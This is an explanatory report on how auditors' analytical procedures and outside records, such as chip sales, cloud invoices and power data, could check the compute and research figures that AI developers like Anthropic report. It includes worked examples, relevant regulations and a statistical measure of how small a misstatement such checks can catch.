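# Checking AI developers' reported compute and research activity with analytical procedures and outside records

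## What AI developers report about compute and research, and who checks it

Analytical procedures are audit tests in which an auditor uses independent data to estimate what a reported figure should be, compares the estimate with the figure and investigates any large difference. Auditors of company accounts use them routinely. The same method could test what AI developers report about their computing power (compute) and research, although much of this is still only proposed.

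In October 2026 Anthropic filed the prospectus for its planned share sale with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It reported spending $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Serving customers took $2.38 billion of that. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion, or about two thirds. Comparing these numbers with other lines of the same prospectus would be a circular check, because the expectation would come from the company's own figures and so could not contradict them. To test the numbers, an outsider needs records that somebody else keeps, such as a chip maker's shipments, a cloud provider's invoices or a utility's meter readings.

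### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, which is about 10^26 (a hundred million billion billion) for the largest models. Chip speed is measured in operations per second.

Developers use several makes of chip. Anthropic, for example, runs Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD. To add such chips together, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed on 8-bit numbers (numbers stored in eight binary digits). An H100 peaks at 1.979 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second and is about half as fast on 16-bit numbers.

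IT power is the electrical power that a data center's computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and other overheads. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total power divided by its IT power, so a data center that draws 130 megawatts at a PUE of 1.3 has 100 megawatts of IT power.

Utilization can mean the share of a chip's peak speed that the work uses or the share of its available hours that it is busy. A chip that is busy 95% of the time may still run at a third of its peak speed. A hypothetical cluster of 100,000 H100e running at 30% of peak speed performs about 5.9 × 10^19 8-bit operations a second and reaches 10^26 operations in 19.5 days. At 40% it needs 14.6 days. With 16-bit numbers, at 30% of the lower peak speed, it needs 39 days. An outsider who knows the exact chips and dates, but not the utilization or number format, can therefore be wrong about the total number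 of operations by a factor of two or more.

Finally, research compute is computing power that a developer spends on experiments, training and internal use, as opposed to serving customers.

### Four kinds of reported figure

Total capacity is the computing power that a developer owns or rents at a given date. It may appear as a number of chips, H100e, gigawatts or money. Anthropic's filing gives it mostly in dollars, without gigawatts or a breakdown by make of chip. Tom's Hardware added up Anthropic's orders to roughly $800 billion. Converting those dollars into H100e requires assuming a price for each kind of chip, which adds error to the result.

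The compute used to train a model is measured in FLOP, and the total depends on whether the developer counts failed runs, trial experiments and later rounds of training that adapt an existing model. Most of the legal thresholds discussed below apply to this total.

The split of compute between research and customers depends partly on bookkeeping. Anthropic told investors that it runs its compute as one shared resource, and it did not disclose how it divides the cost between training, research and serving. Tom's Hardware estimated that free use of Claude cost at most $640 million in the half-year. Counting that as research raises the research share from 66% to 73% (calculated by subtraction from the published totals).

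Research activity has no standard unit. A developer can report staff numbers, experiments run or the share of research that AI systems carry out, as Anthropic did in September 2026 when it published its own rating of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". OpenAI covered the same subject that month in *Research acceleration* (2026), explaining that the public needs to understand how AI drives research progress inside the companies. Both companies chose what to measure. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expert workshop about the automation of AI research convened by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research center. In the summary, CSET described the available evidence as dependent almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

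### What the rules require

Five sets of rules and commitments bear on these figures, and only the European one obliges developers to report a compute figure.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Compute figure required | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Training compute, training time and energy use, for regulators on request | Regulators may demand the documents; no routine audit |
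| California SB 53 | 10^26 | None | None |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | None | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | None | Annual audit from 2028, of safety duties |
| White House accord | None | None | Auditor or evaluator, for safeguards |

Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation. Annex XI lists its contents, including the training time and the computational resources used in training, such as the number of floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request the documentation, but the public does not see it. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission. The Commission's guidance allows a 30% margin of error in the compute estimate. Annex XI also requires the model's energy consumption,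 but a provider that does not know this figure may derive it from the compute, in which case checking one against the other would be circular.

The American state laws use compute to decide which developers they cover. California's law came first, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) stresses how closely the New York and Illinois laws resemble it, including in their definitions and thresholds. But Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports a further condition in New York, that compute costs exceed $100 million. If that condition applies, coverage in New York depends on what a developer spends on compute as well as the number of operations.

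Illinois has the strictest audit rule of the three states. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The report that a developer must publish with each new model has seven basic items, which do not include that total: the developer's website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and the restrictions on use. Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year, must add summaries of their risk assessments and file a yearly disclosure statement on their offices, owners and contacts. That statement must also include any information the state's emergency management agency requires,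 so the agency could apparently ask for FLOP counts.

From January 2028 each large developer must also hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance, a duty that has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor receives all materials reasonably necessary for the work and may have no financial interest in the developer. The audit covers the act's safety duties, and Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes it as a test of whether the company follows its own safety framework. Compute matters only in deciding whether the act covers a company, which it does if the company has trained a model above the threshold, and the company calculates that figure itself. If a developer calculated its largest run at 0.9 × 10^26 when the true figure was 1.2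 × 10^26, it would owe no report and no audit, and nobody would have the task of checking the calculation unless the Attorney General became suspicious.

There is even less at the federal level. One executive order set up a voluntary regime for frontier models but left the director of the National Security Agency to define the compute level, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is also voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies commit to internal controls, a team to test them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the process. As IANS's *Trump,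 tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes them, all four commitments concern model safety, and a developer could honor them all without disclosing any figures about compute. The accord also does not establish a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

Outside evaluators examine many models before release, but they look at capabilities and behavior, often with little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model. Under a voluntary standard in the field, 20 or more are often necessary. In September Anthropic agreed to embed evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture with employee-like access. They could in principle see compute records, though Accenture also has a business relationship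 with Anthropic to promote its tools.

There is more reason to trust the dollar figures in Anthropic's prospectus. US securities law penalizes material misstatements, and outside accountants normally audit the annual accounts in a prospectus and review the half-year ones. Their work covers the money spent on compute, but not FLOP, H100e or the share of research that an AI system led.

### Why a developer might misstate

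A developer near a regulatory threshold can gain by understating its compute. One that stays below 10^26 operations avoids the Illinois audit and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those sums are small beside a multibillion-dollar compute bill, so developers probably care more about avoiding the scrutiny than the fines. That scrutiny may grow. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI development. If governments ever limit how much compute goes into automated research, developers will have a reason to understate their research compute. Competition gives them another reason, since the size of a training run and the division of a compute budget reveal a company's strategy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that even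 basic data such as location or compute capacity could leak sensitive information. A company worried about such leaks would more naturally stay silent than publish a false number, but if it has to publish something, it gains from a low or vague number.

Investors and safety pledges, by contrast, give developers reasons to report high compute figures. Anthropic's offering could raise as much as $100 billion, and the company says customers want more compute than it has, so reporting more capacity suggests to investors that revenue will grow. A company that has pledged compute to safety research has reason to count generously when it reports how much that research received. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had then secured to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and in May 2024 Fortune reported, from unnamed sources, that the team doing that research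 had never received it.

A developer can face pressure both to overstate and to understate the share of its compute that goes to research rather than customers. On Anthropic's revenue of $16.29 billion, reclassifying about $163 million of compute from serving customers to research would raise the margin after serving costs by one percentage point. This is simple arithmetic, not a suggestion that Anthropic has done so. Investors would like the higher margin, but a regulator worried about automated research would see a larger research program. An auditor therefore has to ask who reads a figure before deciding whether to suspect that it is too high or too low. Figures can also be wrong by mistake, because the FLOP count depends so much on definitions.

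### Proposals for outside checks

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended that frontier AI companies publish much of what the rules leave out. Its list includes how they actually divide compute among the stages of training, other research and commercial service; changes in their human research staff and in their use of AI for research; and the ratio of compute used for AI-designed experiments to compute used for human-designed ones. The institute found that US federal and state law requires little public disclosure of such metrics, but it advised against making disclosure compulsory and would reserve legal mandates for information about risk management. It judged the commercial sensitivity manageable because most leading companies probably already know the industry's technical facts. That argument is weaker for an individual company's compute budget,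 where the institute relies instead on the "extraordinary public interest" in the information.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that self-reporting does not replace external verification, and that outsiders can verify, now or soon, the amount of compute and how it is divided between training and use. It describes an arrangement similar to an audit confirmation, in which developers would notify a government or an international body before a large training run, and the cloud provider would verify that notice before granting access to the chips. The board concedes that a developer could avoid this check by renting capacity in another jurisdiction.

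The Institute for Progress also wants government and industry to develop technical verification methods. Meters in data centers could record power draw to indicate what kind of work the chips are doing. Automatic spot checks could re-run a small sample of a company's workloads and compare the results. The institute considers none of these methods mature and, by an optimistic count, finds barely 50 people working on them worldwide. It designed them mainly for agreements between rivals who distrust each other, and thinks domestic enforcement may already be feasible through the threat of legal action. Its most useful idea for an auditor is a simpler one, a registry of AI chips that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security would compile from what chip makers know about their customers. The entries would come from the sellers, so a developer could not adjust them to match its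 own report.

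## How auditors test a figure against their own expectation

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies, and its *AS 2305* governs their use of analytical procedures. Many other countries apply International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 520. The British edition is the Financial Reporting Council (FRC)'s *ISA (UK and Ireland) 520* (2009). A later New Zealand edition is XRB's *ISA (NZ) 520*, and its requirements open with the same words.

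Both standards treat the method as a substantive test, which checks the figures themselves and not just the company's controls over them. The usual alternative is a test of details, in which the auditor inspects individual invoices, contracts or payments. An auditor using an analytical procedure assumes that a sensible relationship among data will continue unless something known has changed it.

### The steps, worked on an office building

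The FRC's edition of ISA 520 gives predicting rental income as its example of a procedure that can provide persuasive evidence, because rents, the number of apartments and vacancy rates nearly determine the total. In an invented example with offices instead of apartments, a company owns 20,000 square meters and reports $5.80 million of rental income for the year.

The auditor begins by choosing a relationship that is plausible and predictable. For example, rental income should equal floor area times average rent times the share of the floor area occupied. This relationship is plausible because leases oblige tenants to pay by the square meter, and predictable because most leases run for several years. The auditor should understand why the figures are related because, as the PCAOB warns, data sometimes appear related when they are not.

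Next the auditor tests the data for the calculation. Under AS 2305, the auditor considers whether the data came from outside the company or, if they came from inside, from people who are not responsible for the figure under test. The auditor also considers whether a well-controlled system produced the data, whether anyone has audited them, and whether the expectation draws on several sources. Here the floor area comes from a surveyor's plan, the rents from signed leases and the occupancy from an outside letting agent. None of these data come from the accounting department, which produced the $5.80 million figure. Under ISA 520, the auditor also considers what the data were for, since a budget that managers set as a goal is a worse predictor than one they set as a forecast.

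At an average rent of $300 per square meter a year and average occupancy of 92%, the auditor expects annual rent of 20,000 × $300 × 0.92, or $5.52 million.

Before comparing, the auditor sets the investigation threshold. It depends mainly on materiality, the size of error that could affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Because small errors in several accounts can add up to a large one, auditors set a "tolerable misstatement" for each account that is lower than materiality for the accounts as a whole. Under ISA 520, the acceptable difference shrinks as the assessed risk rises. The auditor in this example sets the threshold at $150,000.

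The reported income exceeds the expectation by $280,000, so the auditor has to reconsider the expectation, ask management about the difference, and corroborate the answers with other evidence. The property manager explains that a tenant with 2,000 square meters renewed its lease on 1 July at $420. The auditor reads the lease and confirms this. But the renewal adds only 2,000 × $120 × half a year, or $120,000. It raises the expectation to $5.64 million and leaves $160,000 unexplained, which still exceeds the threshold.

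The auditor turns to tests of details and goes through the receipts from around the end of the year. Another tenant paid $150,000 in December for the following January to March, and the company recorded the payment as this year's income. That accounts for all but $10,000 of the difference.

The auditor concludes that the company overstated its rental income by $150,000. The manager's explanation was correct, but an auditor who accepted it without calculating its effect would have missed the error. When the procedure is the main test of an important figure, the PCAOB requires the auditor to document the expectation and the factors behind it, the result of the comparison, and any further work and its results.

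The example involves an honest mistake. A manager who wanted to deceive could add a fictitious tenant to both the accounts and the tenancy records so that the two agreed. The PCAOB similarly notes that managers who override a company's controls can change the relationships that the auditor is analyzing. It concludes that substantive analytical procedures alone "are not well suited to detecting fraud" and are unlikely to provide enough evidence about any significant risk. A developer that deliberately understated a training run would pose such a risk. Records that the developer does not control would help, but an outsider would need other tests as well.

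### What makes an expectation precise

An expectation is precise when only a narrow range of differences between it and the reported figure could arise innocently. A difference outside that range is then more likely to be a misstatement. ISA 520 requires the auditor to judge whether the expectation is precise enough to reveal a material misstatement.

Using more detailed data is often the easiest way to make the expectation more precise. In the office building, the misplaced $150,000 is less than 3% of the year's income, but all of it falls in December, when the expected income is only about $460,000 before the renewal. A monthly comparison would show December about a third too high. The PCAOB generally regards monthly comparisons as more effective than annual ones, and comparisons by location or line of business as more effective than company-wide ones. Detail helps less when the misstatement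 is spread evenly. If a company inflated every month by 3%, no month would stand out, and a manager who knew how the auditor worked might do this deliberately.

A more detailed expectation also exposes factors that offset each other. Suppose the building earned $5.52 million last year and occupancy then fell from 92% to 87%. At the same rent, income should fall to $5.22 million. If the company reports $5.50 million, the difference is $20,000 when the auditor uses last year's income as the expectation, but $280,000 when the auditor adjusts for occupancy.

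Detail improves an expectation less when the underlying relationship is unstable. According to the PCAOB, relationships are more predictable in a stable environment than in a changing one, and less predictable where managers can decide the amounts, for example by delaying advertising. ISA 520 contrasts gross margins, which tend to be consistent from one period to the next, with discretionary expenses "such as research or advertising". An AI developer's electricity use is physically tied to the chips that consume it, but managers can change the split of compute between research and customers by starting a large training run, so last year's split may be a poor guide to this year's.

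A third factor is whether the sources are independent of the company and of each other. Data from outside the company are usually more reliable because the company has less chance to alter them. Sources that are independent of each other also have separate errors, which partly cancel when the estimates are averaged. If two independent estimates each have a typical error of 10%, their average has a typical error of about 7%. But if both estimates take the same chip count from the same news report, averaging them does not reduce an error in that count.

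Auditors do not always judge the precision of their expectations well. McDaniel and Simmons (2007), in *Auditors' Assessment and Incorporation of Expectation Precision in Evidential Analytical Procedures*, found experimentally that auditors considered both how predictable an account was and how detailed the data were. But when the account was less predictable, their assessments did not reflect differences in detail. Research activity is similarly unpredictable, so auditors might give detailed data about it too little credit or coarse data too much.

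The regulator's inspectors found more basic failures. Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, reported in *Chair Williams' Statement on Proposal To Replace Standard on Substantive Analytical Procedures* that some auditors had not developed a precise enough expectation and that others had never set a threshold above which they would investigate a difference. Without one, an auditor can explain away any gap after seeing it.

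### The circular check

The office building example also shows an easy mistake in this procedure. Suppose the auditor cannot obtain the leases and instead calculates the average rent by dividing the reported $5.80 million by the 18,400 occupied square meters, which gives about $315. Multiplying that rent by the occupied area gives an expectation of exactly $5.80 million, and this method would produce a match for any figure the company reported.

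Few auditors would openly base their expectation on the figure they are testing, but that figure can enter the expectation indirectly. A tenancy list used to predict rental income, for example, may come from the same invoices that feed the income account. Similarly, a developer might announce the size of a cluster, a journalist might repeat it, and an analyst might base an estimate on the article. An auditor who used that estimate to test the developer's report would be comparing the developer's report with its own announcement. Auditors can check for this by asking whether their expectation would have changed if the company had reported a different number.

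On 12 June 2024 the PCAOB proposed to replace AS 2305 with a standard that explicitly banned what it called "circular auditing", in which auditors base an expectation on the company's amount or on information derived from that amount. The proposal would also have tightened the rules on plausible relationships, thresholds and what to do about differences. Williams said the existing text largely dated from 1989.

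The accounting profession supported the aim but objected to much of the drafting. The Center for Audit Quality (2024), which represents US public company auditors, wrote that auditors could read "company's amount" to mean any number the company had prepared. It wanted the standard to limit the term to the amount under test and to state directly that an auditor may not develop an expectation on a circular basis. It also complained that the board had not defined "information that is based on the company's amount".

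The Center gave examples of company data that auditors should remain free to use. To test interest expense, an auditor can confirm the recorded long-term debt with the lender, then multiply it by the interest rate. To test payroll, the auditor can multiply last year's audited cost per employee by this year's headcount, or use an audited balance from earlier in the year to predict the remaining months. Each expectation draws on the company's books but not on the figure under test. The Center's reading seems right, and it matters for AI developers because their own records will often be the only detailed ones. An auditor could use a developer's chip inventory to test its reported FLOP, provided the auditor had first checked the inventory against outside evidence and the developer had not calculated the inventory from the reported FLOP.

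Other objections concerned the auditor's freedom of judgment. The proposal would have capped the investigation threshold at tolerable misstatement. The Center wanted no cap, because auditors often combine an analytical procedure with other tests or apply several procedures to parts of an account. It also opposed a new requirement to examine external information whenever an account depends on information the company received from outside, since the rule seemed to apply regardless of risk and might cover most significant accounts. It wanted the board to leave open the possibility that analytical procedures might one day be sufficient for significant risks if data improved. *PCAOB Substantive Analytical Procedures* (2024), from TXCPA in Texas, warned that removing examples and descriptive language from the standard would make it less clear and consistent.

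The requirement for external information is the part of the proposal that comes closest to what outsiders would need to check AI developers. Auditors obtain such evidence through external confirmations, which have their own standard. The cost is a fair concern in an ordinary audit with thousands of invoices, but less so for a developer's compute, which may involve far fewer suppliers and contracts.

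The board never adopted the proposal. As late as December 2025, PCAOB's *Docket 056* (2024) listed only the proposed rule of June 2024. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026) reported that new leaders dropped nearly all pending projects in May 2026. Ho's *PCAOB to Seek Public Input on Standard-Setting Agenda for First Time* (2026) listed the remaining projects as changes to a quality control standard, a program for inspecting the audits of brokers and dealers, and research on data and technology.

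The longer November 2026 agenda in the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* includes fraud, auditor independence, going concern and noncompliance with laws, but not analytical procedures. The summary of the Center for Audit Quality's *Comment Letter to the PCAOB on Standard Setting* (2026) does not include them among the priorities either. The board appears to have dropped the proposal without formally withdrawing it, and it may consider further changes to its older standards later.

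AS 2305 therefore remains in force, and it does not explicitly ban circular checks. However, it describes the auditor's assurance as coming from agreement between recorded amounts and data "derived from other sources", which a circular check cannot supply. The international standard may change sooner. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the ISAs, has issued drafts of ISA 520 and two related standards. Its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) invites comments until 15 December 2026. The IAASB's work plan (2026) aims for final versions in the last quarter of 2027.

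### How small a misstatement a check can catch

The standards call for an expectation that is "precise enough" but don't specify how to measure precision. The formula below provides a measure, taken from the statistical theory of hypothesis tests. It does not appear in AS 2305 or ISA 520.

Let T be the true figure, R the reported one and E the auditor's expectation. E is T multiplied by a random error whose natural logarithm is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. Logarithms suit estimates made by multiplying uncertain quantities, because an estimate of double the true figure is then as likely as an estimate of half. When s is small, it is roughly the typical error as a fraction of the true figure, so s = 0.05 means about 5%.

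Suppose the auditor worries that the company has understated the figure. The auditor calculates ln(E/R) and investigates if it exceeds 1.645s. An honest report, with R equal to T, will exceed that limit 5% of the time by chance. If the true figure is r times the reported one, the probability of an alarm is

Φ(ln r / s − 1.645),

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. For that probability to reach 80%, the value in brackets has to be 0.842, so ln r must equal (1.645 + 0.842)s. The smallest understatement that the check catches 80% of the time is therefore a true-to-reported ratio of exp(2.49s). For 95% it is exp(3.29s).

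The check will catch an understatement with 95% probability only when the true figure divided by the reported one is at least as large as the upper end of the analyst's 90% interval divided by its lower end. The interval around an expectation E runs from E × exp(−1.645s) to E × exp(1.645s), so this ratio is exp(3.29s). If the interval runs from 80 to 120, for example, the true figure must be at least 1.5 times the reported one.

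| Standard error s | Ratio caught half the time (the threshold) | Ratio caught 80% of the time | Ratio caught 95% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| 0.05 | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.18 |
| 0.10 | 1.18 | 1.28 | 1.39 |
| 0.30 | 1.64 | 2.11 | 2.68 |
| 0.50 | 2.28 | 3.47 | 5.18 |

For overstatements, the same numbers apply to the ratio of the reported figure to the true one. An auditor who tests for both overstatement and understatement, with a total false-alarm rate of 5%, has to replace 2.49 and 3.29 with 2.80 and 3.60.

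The second column matters because a check can miss misstatements larger than its threshold. A misstatement exactly as large as the threshold triggers an alarm only half the time, since the error in the expectation is as likely to hide it as to exaggerate it. In the office building, suppose the average rent has a standard error of 1% and the occupancy one of 1.5%. If the two errors are independent, s is the square root of 0.01² + 0.015², or about 0.018. At 5% false alarms, the check would catch an overstatement of about $250,000 with 80% probability. The $150,000 error was too small to be caught reliably, and the auditor found it partly by luck, because the overlooked lease renewal pushed the difference well over the threshold.

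In the example, tolerable misstatement is 2.7% of the expected income. For an expectation to be precise enough to catch an error of that size 80% of the time, with 5% false alarms, s must be no more than about 0.011. An expectation built lease by lease might achieve that, but one built on averages does not.

The formula is also relevant to the dispute about the PCAOB's proposed cap on the threshold. With the threshold at tolerable misstatement, which the proposal would have allowed, the procedure misses half of all misstatements of exactly that size. With a higher threshold, which the Center for Audit Quality wanted to permit, it misses more than half. The Center argued that auditors use other tests too. Two tests that each miss half would together miss a quarter, but only if they are independent. The Center also defended higher thresholds for procedures on separate parts of an account. This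 argument is less convincing, because misstatements in several parts can add up, which is a reason to set a lower threshold for each part.

Splitting a figure into parts also increases the chance of a false alarm. Twelve monthly tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, will raise at least one false alarm in 46% of years with honest reporting. If the typical monthly error is 4%, the auditor can bring the yearly rate back to 5% by raising the monthly threshold from about 7% to 11%. The December error in the office building, at about a third of the month's income, would still exceed that threshold.

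Partial circularity weakens the check in a way that is hard to notice. Suppose an analyst gives half the weight, on the logarithmic scale, to a company's own figure and half to independent data with s = 0.10, and the auditor, unaware of this, uses the normal threshold. The resulting estimate shows only half of any gap, and the ratio that the check catches 80% of the time rises from 1.28 to 1.51. Fewer than one honest report in a thousand triggers an alarm, and an auditor could easily mistake the lack of alarms for a sign that the reports are accurate.

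All of this assumes that the auditor knows s and that the expectation is right on average, and either assumption can fail. An auditor who leaves out a source of error will set s too low and investigate too many honest reports. More precise data will not reduce a consistent bias, such as counting 16-bit operations when the company counted 8-bit ones. The formula also assumes that the error is unrelated to the misstatement, which is false if the company can influence the data. The formula's result is best treated as the most that a check could achieve under good conditions.

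### How often the method has found errors

Since the early 1980s, researchers have used two main methods to study how well analytical procedures work in financial audits. Some went through completed audits and recorded which procedure first drew attention to each error. Others planted errors in real or simulated accounts and counted how many a procedure detected.

Hylas and Ashton (1982), in *Audit Detection of Financial Statement Errors*, examined 281 errors that had required adjustments in 152 audits. Analytical procedures had given the first signal for about 27% of them. Wright and Ashton (1989), in *Identifying Audit Adjustments with Attention-Directing Procedures*, looked at 368 proposed adjustments from 186 engagements. Analytical procedures, conversations with the client and the auditor's expectations from earlier years had together given the first signal for about half of them.

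These shares are high for such inexpensive procedures, but they cover only errors that auditors found, so they are not detection rates. If the auditors in the 152 audits had overlooked as many errors as they found, analytical procedures would have first signaled about 14% of all errors. The studies also don't measure false alarms. Most of the errors were presumably mistakes that the client accepted once the auditor pointed them out, and a company that was hiding a figure would behave differently.

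When the true total is unknown, researchers can test an audit procedure by planting known errors in the figures. *An Investigation of the Use of Preliminary Analytical Review to Provide Substantive Audit Evidence* (Loebbecke and Steinbart, 1987) found that the simple comparisons auditors make when planning an audit were too weak to serve as substantive evidence by themselves. *The Effectiveness of Statistical Analytical Review as a Substantive Auditing Procedure* (Knechel, 1988) simulated audits that used statistical models to form the expectation, and found that these models could replace part of the detailed testing when combined with the detailed tests that remained. The results are compatible because the first study examined rough comparisons used alone, while the second examined more precise expectations combined with detailed testing.

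Wheeler and Pany (1990) subtitled their study *A Best Case Scenario* because they tested the procedures under conditions that ought to favor them. The procedures still missed errors and produced false alarms. The results are a better guide to what the method can do at its best than to what auditors achieve in practice, since in an experiment the researcher knows the underlying data are clean.

Later work pointed to two reasons why practice falls short. One is that auditors can treat a weak test as strong when they like its result. Glover, Prawitt and Wilks (2005), in *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?*, found that auditors gave an imprecise procedure more credit when it showed no significant difference. The other is that the company's figure can influence the auditor even when it is not part of the calculation. Kinney and Uecker (1982), in *Mitigating the Consequences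 of Anchoring in Auditor Judgments*, found that auditors who saw the unaudited figure first tended to set their limits for investigation around it. This makes the check circular, which auditors can avoid by writing down their expectation and threshold before looking at the reported number.

*Using Nonfinancial Measures to Assess Fraud Risk* (Brazel, Jones and Zimbelman, 2009) used data from outside the accounts to compare companies that had committed accounting fraud with competitors that had not. It examined whether each company's financial growth matched the growth of physical quantities such as its facilities. The gap was significantly larger at the fraudulent companies, and it remained a useful warning sign after accounting for other known indicators of fraud. This is encouraging for anyone checking an AI developer's figures, although a statistical difference between groups does not give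 the odds of catching any one company. The result suggests that a company can inflate its accounts more easily than its buildings and equipment. Understatement is the harder case, because a company that wants to look small has to conceal equipment it has.

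## Chip purchase and shipment records

A company's stock of AI chips at the end of a year equals its stock at the start, plus the chips it bought, minus the chips it retired or resold. Auditors check warehouse inventories in much the same way. For a developer that owns its chips, this fleet calculation gives an expected total capacity based largely on other companies' records, because every purchase also appears in a seller's books.

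### The fleet calculation

A hypothetical developer starts the year with 100,000 H100s. During the year it buys 60,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which belong to the newer Blackwell generation and count as 2.53 H100e each. It also retires 10,000 H100s and resells 5,000.

| Item | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening stock | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Plus purchases | 60,000 | 2.53 | 151,800 |
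| Minus retirements | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Minus resales | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Closing stock | 145,000 | | 236,800 |

Suppose the developer reports 160,000 H100e. That is 76,800 H100e below the expected amount, but an auditor who compared it with 145,000 chips without converting them to H100e would suspect a slight overstatement.

Part of the gap may have a legitimate explanation. The auditor finds from delivery notes that 25,000 of the GB200s arrived in December and were still not installed at the end of the year. If the developer reports only working chips, the expected total falls by 63,250 H100e and the gap shrinks to 13,550. The developer then says that it retired 23,550 H100s, not 10,000, which would close the gap exactly but is hard to check. A seller can confirm a purchase and a buyer can confirm a resale, but a scrapped chip may leave no record outside the company, so a developer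 that wanted to understate its compute would do best to exaggerate its retirements.

Somebody also has to verify the opening stock, though errors in it soon become a smaller share of the total. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on the AI industry. If a company's stock grows at the same rate, a 10% error in the opening stock is only about 3% of the closing stock a year later.

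Epoch AI has done a version of this calculation for CoreWeave, a large cloud company that mainly rents out Nvidia chips. CoreWeave disclosed that it had 53,000 chips at the end of 2023 and 250,000 a year later, so Epoch AI counted 197,000 additions, assuming no retirements. For 2025 CoreWeave published only its power capacity, from which Epoch AI estimated that it added about 247,000 more chips. This gave a total of about 497,000 chips in use at the end of 2025, or 781,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 758,000 to 805,000.

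That interval is narrow because the calculation assumes CoreWeave's own chip counts and power figures are correct, so it can't test them. Epoch AI also compared the result with revenue, which is better evidence because customers have to pay it. At assumed rents of $2 or $3 per chip-hour, with customers renting 80% of the hours, the fleet would have earned about $4.93 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. But rents 15% higher or lower would have moved the estimate by about $740 million, so it came within 4% of reported revenue partly by luck.

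Epoch AI adds 79,000 GPUs for chips awaiting installation, but its total rises by only 23,000, from 497,000 to 520,000. The 79,000 is probably in H100e, because the total in that unit rises by 71,000, from 781,000 to 852,000. An auditor who added 79,000 chips without checking the unit would overstate the fleet by more than 50,000.

### What the sellers know

Nvidia publishes its data center revenue every quarter, split into computing and networking equipment. Computing brought in $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. The accounts do not break this down by chip model or named customer, although executives often describe the mix in general terms. Nvidia's sales records have far more detail, but an auditor would need the developer's consent or legal authority to see them.

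Even those records may not name the final owner. Nvidia sells many chips to companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which build them into servers and resell them. Nvidia books the revenue when it delivers to the assembler, so the final owner may appear only on the assembler's invoice. Chips can also end up somewhere other than where the records show. Epoch AI cites a 2026 US indictment that accuses Supermicro employees of illegally shipping at least $500 million of Nvidia servers to China. It also cites an allegation that Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had ordered. If that is true, purchase records would have overstated Megaspeed's fleet by the same number.

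Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips have fewer purchase records, because for years the companies that designed them were also the only buyers. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates their number by dividing Google's share of Broadcom's AI revenue by an estimated price per chip, which it builds up from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Trainium, it relies mainly on Amazon's own disclosure. Amazon said it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, which is about 920,000 H100e at their rated speed. Because that number comes from Amazon, an auditor could not use it to test Amazon's reporting. Anthropic planned to buy large numbers of TPUs in 2026, which would create a purchase record for a developer that has so far rented nearly all its compute.

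Epoch AI checks its chip totals by comparing the components they would have required with its estimates of the supply of silicon wafers, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, after adjusting for manufacturing delays and unsold stock. If the chips needed more memory than the world produced, the totals would be too high. The comparison does not help determine who owns the chips.

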